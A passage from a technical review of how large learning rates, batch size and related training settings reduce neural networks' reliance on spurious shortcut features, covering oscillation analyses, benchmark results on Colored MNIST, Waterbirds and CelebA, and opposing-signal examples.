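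where every $g_t$ is zero or positive and the approximation holds for moderate swings. The first term is the small-rate law. The second is the extra growth, and both undershooting and overshooting add to it. If $F$ settles at 1, the terms fade and their sum stays finite. If $F$ never settles while the strong coefficient stays within bounds, the sum keeps growing, and the weak coefficient grows exponentially.

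### The argument in the paper

Lu and colleagues reach the same conclusion by adding up the steps themselves instead of their logarithms. Between steps $t_0$ and $t_1$, the strong coefficient changes by

$$a_{t_1} - a_{t_0} = k \sum_{s=t_0}^{t_1-1} (1 - F_s)\, a_s.$$

The left-hand side stays bounded however long training lasts, so the upward and downward steps on the right must nearly balance. Each residual is multiplied by $a_s$, which is large when $F$ is above 1 and small when $F$ is below 1, as long as the strong feature supplies most of the output. The shortfalls must therefore add up to more than the overshoots.

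The equation for this conclusion in the main text appears to have a sign error. It sets the sum of $yf - 1$ equal to the sum of $1 - yf$, and only the second sum is positive. The 2024 conference version by Lu and colleagues has the same error, but the appendix lemma in the 2023 version has the correct sign, so the argument still holds.

That lemma also puts a number on the surplus. Suppose the output stays at least $\delta$ away from the label at every step. Then over $T$ steps

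$$\sum_t (1 - F_t) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta\left(1 - \sqrt{1.05 - \delta}\right) T - C,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $T$. (The 1.05 instead of 1 allows for the neurons of the other class.) For $\delta = 0.3$, the guaranteed surplus is about 0.02 per step. From this, Lu and colleagues derive exponential growth of the weak coefficient. The time they allow for learning the weak feature is proportional to $m/(\eta\|\mathbf{v}\|^2)$, apart from a factor that depends on $\delta$ and a logarithm of the starting scale.

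A network of eight neurons illustrates the one-example case. At a learning rate of 0.5, the output oscillates around the label and the weak coefficients rise over 300 steps. At 0.1, the output settles within 100 steps and the weak coefficients stay at their initial scale.

### When the oscillation lasts

The argument so far takes lasting oscillation for granted. Whether it occurs depends on $k$. While $B$ is negligible, $F$ equals $A$, and squaring the strong coefficient's update gives a rule for the output alone:

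$$F_{t+1} = F_t\,\big(1 + k(1-F_t)\big)^2.$$

Near $F = 1$, the derivative of the right-hand side is $1 - 2k$, so each step multiplies a small error by $1-2k$, and the error dies away if $k < 1$. The learning rate at which oscillation begins to last is therefore

$$\eta = \frac{m}{2\|\mathbf{u}\|^2}.$$

The general stability threshold gives the same learning rate. When the strong feature alone fits the example, the sharpness is $4\|\mathbf{u}\|^2/m$, and the threshold is where this equals $2/\eta$.

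The rule for $F$ is also the one that Hofmann obtains for the square of the weight in his one-weight loss, with $k$ in place of his learning rate. For $k$ between 1 and $\sqrt{5} - 1$ (about 1.24), the output therefore settles into a stable alternation between two values whose sum is $1 + 1/k$ and whose product is $1/k^2$. Since the two values average $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+1/k)$, the mean residual is

$$\frac{k-1}{2k},$$

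which is zero at the threshold and positive above it.

Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *From Stability to Chaos*, analyse the same rule independently, written in terms of $z = k(F-1)$. They prove that up to $k = 1$ the output converges to the label from almost every starting point between 0 and $1 + 2/k$, and that no two-step cycle exists. Their analysis covers two-layer networks with a quadratic activation, a fixed output layer and perpendicular training examples. Together the two papers give the following picture for this model:

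| Value of $k$ | Behaviour of the output |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | rises to the label without crossing it |
| 0.5 to 1 | overshoots, but the swings die out |
| 1 to 1.24 | alternates between two values |
| 1.24 to 1.60 | longer cycles and chaos, within bounds |
| Above 1.60 | an overshoot can make the strong coefficient negative |

The first row assumes that the output starts near zero. Squared ReLU and quadratic neurons differ in the last row. A quadratic neuron gives the same output when its coefficient changes sign, and Chen and colleagues find that training remains bounded up to $k = 2$ and diverges above that. With squared ReLU, a strong coefficient that turns negative has no output and no gradient on this example, so it can't recover. All the strong coefficients share the same factor, so they switch off together, leaving only the weak feature to fit the example. On data with both labels,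 a neuron with a negative coefficient would also respond to the strong feature in examples of the opposite class, so the outcome is unlikely to be as clean.

The threshold at $k = 1$ reveals a problem in the one-example theorem of Lu and colleagues. Their main text requires a learning rate above $m/(4\|\mathbf{u}\|^2)$, or $k > 0.5$, and output that stays at least $\delta$ from the label at every step. But the output only starts to overshoot at $k = 0.5$. The formal version restricts $k$ to between 0.5 and 0.8 and $\delta$ to between 0.2 and 0.8. Hofmann shows that the loss falls at every step up to $k \approx 0.83$, as do Chen and colleagues, so the oscillations die out within the formal range.

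A direct check also shows that the two assumptions of the formal one-example theorem contradict each other while the weak part is small. As it rises from a small starting value, the output can reach at most $4(1+k)^3/(27k)$. At $k = 0.8$ this is 1.08, but the smallest allowed $\delta$ requires 1.2. The output can't stay below 0.8 forever either, because it grows whenever it is below 1. The mechanism still works once $k$ is above 1. At about $k = 1.06$, the two-step cycle is wide enough to stay 0.2 away from the label.

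### A worked example

The main simulation of Lu and colleagues uses $m = 8$ and feature lengths of 2 and 0.4, so the threshold is $\eta = 1$. Their large learning rate of 1.2 gives $k = 1.2$ and $k' = 0.048$, inside the range where the two-step cycle is stable.

If $F$ starts at 0.0025, so that the strong coefficient has to grow 20-fold, the first twelve values are 0.003, 0.012, 0.058, 0.262, 0.931, 1.092, 0.865, 1.168, 0.744, 1.271, 0.578 and 1.312. The output comes within 7% of the label after four steps, but then its swings widen. It eventually alternates between about 0.535 and 1.299, with a mean of 0.917. Small disturbances of this cycle shrink to 68% of their size every two steps.

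One cycle changes the coefficients as follows:

| | Output too low | Output too high | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output $F$ | 0.535 | 1.299 | mean 0.917 |
| Residual $1-F$ | 0.465 | −0.299 | sum 0.167 |
| Factor for strong coefficient | 1.558 | 0.642 | product 1.000 |
| Factor for weak coefficient | 1.0223 | 0.9857 | product 1.00768 |

The strong coefficient rises by 56% and then falls by 36%, which takes it back to where it started. The weak coefficient gains 2.2% and then loses 1.4%. Its net gain of 0.77% per two-step cycle compounds to about 46-fold growth in 1,000 steps.

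Adding up the steps as the paper does gives the same balance. The size of the strong coefficient, taken as the square root of the output, is 0.731 in the low state and 1.140 in the high state. Multiplying each value by the size of its residual gives about 0.34, so the upward and downward steps are equal even though the residuals are not. The mean residual is 0.083, about four times the surplus the lemma guarantees for swings of this size.

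For any $k$ in the range of the stable two-step cycle, the weak coefficient's factor over a cycle is exactly

$$1 + \alpha(1-\alpha)(k-1).$$

By this formula, growth is zero at the threshold, and raising $\eta$ from 10% to 20% above the threshold doubles the gain per cycle. Weak features take longer to grow because $\alpha$ falls with the square of their length. The formal one-example theorem requires $\mathbf{v}$ to be at least a hundred times shorter than $\mathbf{u}$. If it were exactly a hundred times shorter, 46-fold growth would take about 380,000 steps at $k = 1.2$.

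The weak feature grows much more slowly under oscillation than it would with no strong feature at all. Without $\mathbf{u}$, the residual would stay near 1 at first and the weak coefficient would grow 4.8% per step, reaching 46-fold growth in about 82 steps. With $\mathbf{u}$, the mean residual is a twelfth as large, so the same growth takes about twelve times as long. For a network trained on examples that contain $\mathbf{u}$, however, the relevant comparison is with the small learning rate, at which the weak coefficient grows about 13% and then stops growing permanently.

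### What ends the growth

The weak feature's output depends on the square of its coefficient, so when the coefficient grows 46-fold, $B$ grows about 2,100-fold. The figure of 46 therefore holds only if $B$ starts well below 0.0001. As $B$ becomes a noticeable part of the output, less remains for the strong feature to fit, and its swings shrink.

To find where this stops, consider the points at which the network fits the example perfectly, $A + B = 1$. Close to such a point, each step multiplies the output error by

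$$1 - 2(kA + k'B).$$

The oscillation dies out once $kA + k'B$ is below 1. With $A = 1 - B$, this happens when

$$B > \frac{k-1}{k-k'},$$

which is 0.174 in the worked example. The weak feature grows until it supplies about a sixth of the output, and then the output settles at the label. With no residual left, both coefficients keep their values. If the weights start with a standard deviation of 0.01, $B$ starts at about 0.000008 on average. It would reach roughly 0.015 after 1,000 steps and half its final level after about 1,300. Training at a small rate from the same start would leave it near 0.00001.

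This calculation also connects the growth of the weak feature with flatness. All the points with $A + B = 1$ have zero loss, but their sharpness differs:

$$\frac{4}{m}\,\big(A\|\mathbf{u}\|^2 + B\|\mathbf{v}\|^2\big).$$

When the strong feature supplies the whole output, the sharpness in the worked example is 2, above the stability threshold of 1.67. Output supplied by the weak feature adds only 1/25 as much curvature per unit, so the sharpness falls as output moves to the weak feature, and it reaches the threshold at $B = 0.174$. This is an example of the self-stabilization that Damian and colleagues describe. In this model, flatter solutions use more of the weak feature, so the same movement lowers the sharpness and improves feature learning. Hofmann finds a similar drift in a model whose output is the product of two weights. As long as the residual oscillates, the weights become more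 equal in size and the loss becomes flatter.

The connection depends on the weak feature being short. A feature that is weak because it is hard to fit, such as the parity of a long string of bits, need not have lower curvature, and nothing in the model implies that oscillation would favour it.

In an absent-feature test, the weak feature's contribution of 0.17 is enough for a correct answer as long as noise contributes less. It is not enough in a conflicting-feature test if the network has also learned the mirror-image example for the other class, because the strong feature then contributes 0.83 towards the wrong label. The weak feature would outweigh the strong one only if $k$ exceeded about 1.9, and at such values the strong coefficients can switch off.

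Lu and colleagues show that once $B$ reaches $\delta$, it never again falls below $\delta/2$. Their formal one-example theorem guarantees the weak feature a final advantage of at least $\delta/4$ in the correct class. But the proof assumes that the output stays at least $\delta$ away from the label at every step, however long training lasts. In the worked example, the growth of the weak feature ends the oscillation, so the assumption can describe training while the weak feature is growing, but not the state at the end.

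### Oscillation from noise

The extra growth $g_t$ depends on the size of the residual, not its cause. Random label errors would also keep the residual from vanishing, even at a learning rate below the threshold. Hofmann reports a corresponding effect in his two-weight model, where persistent label noise makes the weights more equal without any instability.

Noise can replace the oscillation in this setting, but it works slowly, because the extra growth also has a factor of $k^2$, and therefore of the learning rate squared. If each step at $\eta = 0.1$ adds a fresh random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the label, the weak coefficient grows by a factor of 2.7 about every 19,000 steps, compared with about every 260 steps in the noiseless oscillation at $\eta = 1.2$. Any persistent fluctuation, random or not, directly increases the weaker feature's coefficient here, whereas in the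 proof of Li and colleagues, noise helps by delaying the learning of the other pattern.

The one-example case requires squared loss. Under cross-entropy, a single example has no target to overshoot, so the factor that replaces $1 - F$ shrinks toward zero as the output grows, and the sum of the extra terms stays finite. At any learning rate, the weak coefficient then follows the small-rate law apart from a bounded gain.

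## Tests on data with spurious correlations, 2025

The one-example argument of Lu and colleagues doesn't apply to cross-entropy, the usual loss for image classifiers. Barsbey and colleagues varied the learning rate with this loss on eleven data sets and report that networks trained at larger rates rely less on spurious features. They propose a different mechanism, which depends on training examples where the spurious feature predicts the wrong label.

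### The data and the stopping rule

Six of the data sets have an artificial shortcut:

| Data set | Core feature | Shortcut | Bias-conflicting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | parity of a long bit string | parity of a shorter one | 10% |
| Moon-star | shape of an object | its quadrant of the image | 10% |
| Colored MNIST | shape of a digit | its colour | 2.5% |
| Double MNIST | left digit | brighter right digit | 2.5% |
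| MNIST-CIFAR | photograph | digit joined to it | 10% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object | type of image corruption | 10% |

In all six data sets, the core feature determines the label, so a network could fit every training example without using the shortcut. MNIST-CIFAR extends the joined images of Shah and colleagues to ten classes. Their digits always matched the label, but in MNIST-CIFAR one in ten matches a wrong class. For fully connected networks, the share of mismatched examples in the last two data sets is 25%. On the unbiased test sets, a network that used only the shortcut would be right about half the time on the first two data sets, which have two classes, and about 10% of the time on the other four, which have ten.

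The tests used fully connected networks, a VGG-like convolutional network, ResNets with 18 and 50 layers, and a 101-layer Wide ResNet. Each network trained at a constant learning rate, with no penalty on its weights, until it classified every training example correctly. This rule gives slow networks as many steps as they need, which is fairer than stopping them all after the same number of steps. The networks may stop at different losses, but that seems to matter little. When Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet18 on Colored MNIST until the loss was below 0.00001, its test accuracy hardly changed after it had fitted all the examples.

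The experiments raised the learning rate until training diverged or test accuracy dropped by more than 25% in any of the runs (usually at least three per setting). They therefore cover the range in which large rates work and don't measure how quickly accuracy falls beyond it.

### How much the learning rate changes

For each network, this table gives the lowest and highest unbiased test accuracy across the learning rates, in per cent:

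| Network | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 72.7–76.1 | 69.3–72.5 | 35.2–35.4 |
| Convolutional | 88.2–91.5 | 84.0–94.6 | 24.5–41.7 |
| ResNet18 | 68.3–91.5 | 85.4–95.6 | 26.2–47.5 |
| ResNet50 | 55.7–86.4 | 42.0–95.7 | 23.3–34.4 |
| Wide ResNet | 61.6–85.3 | 43.1–96.1 | 24.9–33.5 |

Barsbey and colleagues report that accuracy generally rises with the learning rate, though the lowest accuracy may not come from the smallest rate. On Colored MNIST, the spread between the lowest and highest accuracy is 3 to 4 percentage points for the fully connected network, 23 for ResNet18 and 31 for ResNet50. On Double MNIST, it exceeds 50 points for the two largest networks. The widest spread, from 24.2% to 93.1%, came from a ResNet50 trained on Colored MNIST with a different optimiser, PSGD.

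Barsbey and colleagues conclude that the learning rate matters more as networks become more expressive. On Colored MNIST, it matters more for the ResNets because they do worse than the simpler convolutional network at the least favourable rates. At the best rate, the simpler network matches ResNet18 and beats ResNet50. The pattern doesn't hold on MNIST-CIFAR, where accuracy varies across learning rates by 21 points for ResNet18 but only 9 for the Wide ResNet. The researchers tried a narrower range of rates on the Wide ResNet, which may explain the difference. A fully connected network can also be sensitive to the learning rate, since accuracy on the parity data ranged from 55.3% to 85.7%.

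Many of the "large" learning rates are ordinary. The ResNet18 runs on Colored MNIST used rates from 0.001 to 0.25, which includes the usual 0.1. For someone who already trains at 0.1, the results are mainly a reason to avoid much smaller rates. On the harder MNIST-CIFAR data, ResNet18 still misclassified more than half of the test images even at the best rate.

The large learning rate may be needed only briefly. In one experiment, researchers trained a ResNet18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 and dropped the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 at a chosen step. Dropping it after 1,000 steps (two epochs at a batch size of 100) kept almost all of the benefit. On Colored MNIST, the effect of the starting rate also persisted when the researchers cut every rate to a tenth of its initial value after 1,000 steps.

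### Other ways to reach the same accuracy

A large learning rate is not the only setting that reduces reliance on a shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet18 while varying one other setting at a time. The highest unbiased accuracies were:

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 47.5% | 96.4% |
| Batch size | 90.3% | 46.2% | 96.6% |
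| Momentum | 91.2% | 46.4% | 95.7% |
| L1 penalty on weights | 90.3% | 46.1% | 95.9% |
| L2 penalty on weights | 89.7% | 47.1% | 97.1% |
| Focal loss | 91.8% | 40.4% | 95.9% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 91.0% | 34.1% | 95.8% |
| Large rate with L2 penalty | 94.3% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

An L1 penalty adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss, and an L2 penalty adds their squares. Focal loss reduces the influence of examples that the network already classifies confidently. Sharpness-aware minimisation is designed to find weights where the loss is low and stays low at nearby values.

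A large learning rate has only a small lead in accuracy, and on Double MNIST a smaller batch or an L2 penalty did slightly better. Barsbey and colleagues claim more broadly that a large rate consistently combines accuracy with strong use of the core feature and a network that can be shrunk without losing much accuracy. The best results came from combining a large rate with an L2 penalty. However, *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work as Intended?* reports that regularisation can suppress causal features along with spurious ones.

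Two of these alternatives, momentum and batch size, have effects similar to those of the learning rate. With momentum $\beta$, a steady gradient eventually moves the weights $1/(1-\beta)$ times as far per step, so raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.99 resembles a 90-fold increase in the learning rate. Smaller batches add noise, as larger steps do. It's therefore not surprising that both sweeps reach nearly the same accuracy.

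Sharpness-aware minimisation, which is designed to find flat regions, is a more independent comparison. If large rates help because of flatness, it should do about as well. It does on the two digit data sets, but on MNIST-CIFAR it achieves only about a third of the improvement. This is further evidence that flatness isn't enough, although the method may have found a different kind of flat region.

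### Photographs of faces, birds and everyday objects

CelebA and Waterbirds contain natural photographs with a known shortcut. In Waterbirds, the shortcut is the background, which matches the type of bird, waterbird or landbird, in most images. For these data sets, Barsbey and colleagues used a Swin Transformer, an image network that uses attention instead of convolutions. The network was already trained on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and they fine-tuned it with the optimiser AdamW.

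On CelebA, accuracy on the worst-performing group ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% across learning rates from 0.0000001 to 0.0001. The improvement of 7 points is modest, and even the best network scored below the 50% expected from guessing on that group. The paper describes gender as the label and hair colour as the shortcut. Puli and colleagues use the same photographs with these roles swapped, so their figure of 72.8% for ordinary training with tuned settings isn't comparable. Barsbey and colleagues report a similar benefit on Waterbirds.

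AdamW rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so its learning rates can't be compared with those of SGD. The choice of optimiser itself also affects accuracy. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), networks trained on joined digits and photographs had a worst-group accuracy of 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, a close relative of AdamW. Decoding the core feature from the SGD network's internal representation gave a worst-group accuracy of 71%, which shows that the network contained much of the information it had failed to use.

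CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have no labelled shortcuts. Large rates raise accuracy on these data sets too, and Barsbey and colleagues think that part of the reason is hidden spurious correlations, such as typical backgrounds. To find out which pixels a network uses, they apply a method called Integrated Gradients. It compares the image $x$ with a reference image $x'$ and gives pixel $i$ the score

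$$(x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + s(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,ds.$$

The integral averages the output's sensitivity to that pixel as the reference image gradually changes into the real one. Networks trained at higher learning rates had scores that were less spread out over the image, and a smaller share of their scores fell on the background, as marked by DeepLabV3, a program that separates objects from their surroundings.

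The paper's example images are weaker evidence than these two measures. For CIFAR, the researchers trained ten networks at each of two learning rates and chose test images that more than 75% of the large-rate networks but fewer than 25% of the small-rate networks classified correctly. On images chosen this way, the small-rate networks will almost certainly appear to rely on the wrong features.

Integrated Gradients gives a pixel that matches the reference image a score of zero even if the network depends on it, and the measured background share depends on how well DeepLabV3 segments images of 32 × 32 pixels. A second attribution method, DeepLift, gave similar pictures on CIFAR-10, so the result is less likely to be an artefact of Integrated Gradients. But neither method can show that the large-rate networks were more accurate because they relied less on backgrounds. Replacing the backgrounds,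 as Xiao and colleagues did, would test that more directly.

On the artificial data, Barsbey and colleagues also measure use of the core feature by computing how much more strongly individual neurons respond to their preferred class than to the others on unbiased test images. The score rose from 0.38 to 0.63 for ResNet18 on Colored MNIST. On Double MNIST, where the two digits occupy different pixels, the score followed the same pattern as the attribution scores. The score is not fully independent of accuracy, because a network that classifies unbiased images well will usually have neurons that respond differently to different classes.

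### Confident errors

The proposed mechanism starts early in training, when a network has learned the shortcut but not yet the core feature. The network correctly classifies examples that match the shortcut but misclassifies the bias-conflicting ones. A large learning rate makes the weights and outputs grow quickly, so these errors become confident. Cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily, so the few conflicting examples come to dominate the loss.

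With two classes, let every output have the same size $M$. The loss is then $\log(1 + e^{-M})$ on an example that matches the shortcut and $\log(1 + e^{M})$ on one that conflicts with it. If a fraction $p$ of the examples conflict, their share of the total loss is

$$\frac{p\log(1+e^{M})}{p\log(1+e^{M}) + (1-p)\log(1+e^{-M})}.$$

The gradient with respect to the output is $1/(1+e^{M})$ in size on a matching example and $1/(1+e^{-M})$ on a conflicting one. The conflicting examples' share of the combined gradient is therefore

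$$\frac{p\,e^{M}}{p\,e^{M} + 1 - p}.$$

For $p = 0.025$, as in Colored MNIST, this gives:

| Size of output $M$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the loss | 10% | 30% | 62% | 85% | 95% |
| Share of the gradient | 7% | 16% | 34% | 58% | 79% |

Barsbey and colleagues prove that if a factor $k$ multiplies all the outputs of a network that follows the shortcut, the ratio of the loss on conflicting examples to the loss on matching examples grows as $k e^{\alpha k}$, where $\alpha$ is the margin on matching examples before scaling. The conflicting examples' share of the gradient rises more slowly than their share of the loss, because the loss on an error keeps growing with the network's confidence while the slope of the loss levels off at 1.

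The proposition concerns the size of the outputs and doesn't mention the learning rate. The paper links the two through earlier findings that weights grow faster at large learning rates. But outputs also grow at small rates, only more slowly. In the two-class example, matching examples raise the shortcut's output and conflicting ones lower it. The two effects balance at $e^M = 39$, or $M \approx 3.66$. A network that could use only the shortcut would converge to this value at any small learning rate, and the conflicting examples would already account for 79% of its loss. A real network may never reach this value at a small rate, because it can memorise the conflicting examples first.

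With a large learning rate, a single step can carry $M$ well past 3.66. The conflicting examples then push the shortcut's output back, so the output can oscillate under cross-entropy too.

Confident errors don't increase the push towards the core feature. Every example pushes that feature the same way, with an average strength of

$$\frac{p}{1+e^{-M}} + \frac{1-p}{1+e^{M}},$$

which falls from 0.28 at $M = 1$ to 0.03 at $M = 5$. Most of the loss now comes from conflicting examples, but there are few of them, and the matching ones have almost stopped contributing. The core feature benefits only after the conflicting examples have weakened the shortcut. If $M$ drops from 5 back to 1, the push towards the core feature becomes nine times as strong, because the matching examples are no longer well fitted and can teach the network something again. On this reading, the large rate works by repeatedly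 undoing gradient starvation.

Barsbey and colleagues similarly suggest that large updates repeatedly reset the parts of the network that use the shortcut, and they compare this with the catapult. In a second proposition, they state that the gradient for these parts becomes much larger than the gradient for the parts that use the core feature. They assume that the output is the sum of a core part, a spurious part and a remainder, and that the core part has already settled on a stable rule. The core part's gradient on conflicting examples is then zero by assumption, so the proposition can't explain how the network learned the core feature.

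*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcut learning isn't confined to any single block of layers and seems to depend on interactions between layers. A network could still have separate core and spurious parts that each run through all the layers, but the finding makes it less plausible that a real network is a simple sum of the two.

Experiments on two networks give some direct evidence of resets. In a ResNet18 trained on Colored MNIST at a learning rate of 0.1, almost all neurons that responded more to the digit than to its colour after about ten steps still did so at the end of training, while neurons that responded more to colour often changed. In a fully connected network, the researchers show a neuron whose use of colour grows until a large update cuts it back. They presume that conflicting examples caused such updates.

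The mechanism needs examples in which the shortcut conflicts with the label, so it can't explain every benefit of a large learning rate. In the patch experiment of Li and colleagues, the patch never pointed to a wrong class, yet the large rate still helped. The mechanism also requires the network to learn the shortcut first. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) notes that networks learn the shortcuts in Waterbirds and CelebA very early, and studies shortcuts that networks learn later. Barsbey and colleagues chose data in which the shortcut is the simpler feature, so their results may not apply to shortcuts that networks learn slowly.

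### Does the loss ratio show cause?

In their main test of the mechanism, Barsbey and colleagues measured how much of each batch's loss came from the conflicting examples and took the highest share reached during training. This maximum correlated very strongly with unbiased test accuracy across learning rates, on several data sets and with more than one network.

This correlation would also appear if the learning rate affected the loss share and accuracy separately. A larger rate increases the outputs, which raises the loss share. It also increases noise and instability, either of which could improve accuracy independently of the loss share. To show that the loss share affects accuracy, an experiment would have to change the share while keeping the learning rate fixed, or keep the share low at a large rate, for example by limiting how much any one example can contribute to an update.

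Focal loss comes close to the first of these experiments. It multiplies the loss on each example by $(1-\pi)^\gamma$, where $\pi$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. In the two-class example with $M = 1$, setting $\gamma = 2$ raises the conflicting examples' share of the loss from 10% to 44%. Accuracy on Colored MNIST ranged from 68.2% to 91.8% as $\gamma$ varied, and the best result gave almost the full benefit of a large learning rate. On MNIST-CIFAR, focal loss reached only 40.4%, compared with 47.5% for the large rate. Giving more weight to hard examples can produce much of the improvement, but the large rate seems to have an additional effect on the harder data set. The comparison isn't exact, because focal loss also changes the gradient in other ways.

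### Larger outputs or more even margins

Puli and colleagues had suggested a different reason for the benefit. They argued that cross-entropy favours the shortcut because it drives a network towards the maximum margin. Large learning rates and weight decay (an L2 penalty) might make training too unstable to reach that margin, which would keep the margins small and more even across examples.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay. The best network had a loss of about 0.4 both on examples that matched the shortcut and on those that conflicted with it. A run with a smaller learning rate had a higher loss on the conflicting examples. But weight decay also differed between these two runs, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference was due to the learning rate.

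Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their networks trained at a large learning rate were more accurate than those trained at a small one, but their losses on matching and conflicting examples were less even. They measured this by dividing the average loss on matching examples by the average loss on conflicting ones, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal losses. On Colored MNIST the ratio was 0.0039 at the small rate and 0.0034 at the large rate. On Double MNIST it was 0.0095 at the small rate and 0.0000074 at the large rate.

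This contradicts the idea that large learning rates generally equalise the losses. It is weaker evidence about the margins, because the ratio also depends on the size of the outputs. If a network has a margin of 5 on matching examples and 4 on conflicting ones, the ratio is 0.37. Tripling all its outputs lowers the ratio to 0.05, although the margins stay in the same proportion to each other. The output growth that Barsbey and colleagues describe could therefore cause part of the difference.

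The two groups also trained their networks differently. Puli and colleagues used weight decay, which holds outputs down, and chose the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Barsbey and colleagues used no weight penalty in their main experiments and trained until the network fitted all the training data. Each account could be right in its own setting, and a large learning rate combined with an L2 penalty gave good results, which suggests that the two effects can add up.

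### Sparsity as a by-product

Andriushchenko and colleagues had found that large learning rates lead to sparse features, so a network might drop the shortcut because it keeps fewer features. Barsbey and colleagues measured two kinds of simplicity, the sparsity of the activations in the layer before the output and prunability, which is the proportion of test accuracy that remains after they remove between 10% and 90% of the neurons or filters.

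As the learning rate rose, accuracy and prunability improved before the activations became sparser, so sparsity in that layer can't have caused the first improvements. Barsbey and colleagues conclude that large rates cause sparsity but don't produce robustness through it. Sparsity could still contribute at higher rates. Andriushchenko and colleagues also used a slightly different measure, the share of neurons that are both active and distinct, which might start to fall at a lower learning rate.

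Prunability and accuracy rise together, so the timing doesn't rule out prunability as a cause. But Barsbey and colleagues report that averaging the weights of several trained networks, a technique known as a model soup, separates robustness from compressibility.

### A second group, and batch size

Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, also find that networks trained with SGD rely less on shortcuts at larger learning rates, and they add that smaller batches have the same effect. *The Silent Helper* reports the same pattern for worst-group accuracy. Both papers support the main observation of Barsbey and colleagues but explain it differently.

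The explanation builds on work by Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They prove that at small but finite learning rates, SGD on average follows the slope of a modified loss. If $L_j$ is the loss on batch $j$ and an epoch has $K$ batches, the modified loss is

$$L + \frac{\eta}{4K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \|\nabla L_j\|^2.$$

For small batches, the strength of the added term is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If a network depends on a shortcut, its gradient on a batch with many examples that conflict with the shortcut is very different from its gradient on a batch with none. The added term penalizes such a network more than one that treats all the examples alike.

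More detailed figures are available from a third-party summary of the paper, Papernotes' *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*. For each batch size, the researchers tried six learning rates and kept the best worst-group accuracy:

| Batch size | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67.5% | 79.7% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 77.7% | 51.9% |
| 64 | 67.5% | 67.9% | 40.5% |
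| 256 | 64.7% | 68.2% | 45.0% |

Small batches clearly help on Waterbirds, but the CelebA results are erratic, and a batch size of 256 does almost as well there as a batch size of 8. On Waterbirds, the best accuracy differs by batch size. It would be about equal if only the ratio of learning rate to batch size mattered, because a larger rate could then make up for a larger batch. Perhaps training with large batches becomes unstable before the ratio is high enough, or the six learning rates tested didn't go high enough. According to the same summary, worst-group accuracy rises with the learning rate up to a point, then falls as training becomes unstable.

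Mirzaie and colleagues also report that full-batch gradient descent does not have this benefit and may even increase reliance on the shortcut. This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that catapults improve features in full-batch training, but the two results may hold at different learning rates, because the modified loss describes small steps and catapults happen when steps are too large for this approximation. Randomness does not always help, however. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes from experiments on two-class coloured digits that randomness at the level of the data can keep a shortcut dominant.

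### Language models and fine-tuning

A brief search in October 2026 found no study that varied only the learning rate and measured shortcut use in a large language model. The closest results concern batch size. According to Papernotes, Mirzaie and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model by current standards, at a fixed learning rate on two tasks. In CivilComments, the model decides whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 60.7% with batches of 8 and 53.7% with batches of 128. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words are the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy differed by only 1.6 points between batches of 8 and 256. If the effect depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, a larger learning rate should help too, but these experiments don't test that.

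Other recent work shows that fine-tuning can strengthen shortcuts, but it does not compare learning rates. In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning a model that answers questions about videos did not improve its accuracy on one benchmark, but raised its accuracy from the text alone by 17.0 points. *Belief-Sim* (2026) removed a shortcut feature from the inputs of fine-tuned language models and counted how often the predicted label changed. On one data set, 11% of a Qwen model's predictions changed when all its weights had been fine-tuned, and none changed when only the final part had been. The choice of which weights to train may therefore matter more than how far they move.

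A direct test would also have to separate the learning rate from the length of training. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned vision and language models with two common class-balancing methods and found that worst-group accuracy could fall as training continued. A model trained with a larger learning rate may simply be further along in that decline after the same number of epochs.

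## Which training examples drive the oscillation and which gain from it, 2023 to 2026

In most of the data that Barsbey and colleagues used, researchers had planted the examples that conflict with the strong feature, but ordinary photographs contain such examples too. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) found them by looking for the images that a network's oscillation affects most. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, recorded the loss on every training image, and picked out the images whose loss rose most and those whose loss fell most at a given step.

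Many of these images belonged to pairs of groups that shared a prominent feature but had different labels. In one pair, planes and other objects both appeared against a blue sky, and in another, cars and trucks both had visible wheels and headlights. When the loss on one group rose, the loss on the other fell, and the next step reversed the change. Rosenfeld and Risteski call such a feature an opposing signal, because the gradients of the two groups point in opposite directions.

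They found the same pattern in text when they trained GPT-2, a small language model. Some of the largest swings came from passages that end in a colon. The next token is sometimes a line break and sometimes the word "the", so a network that predicts one of them after every colon does badly on the passages where the other comes next.

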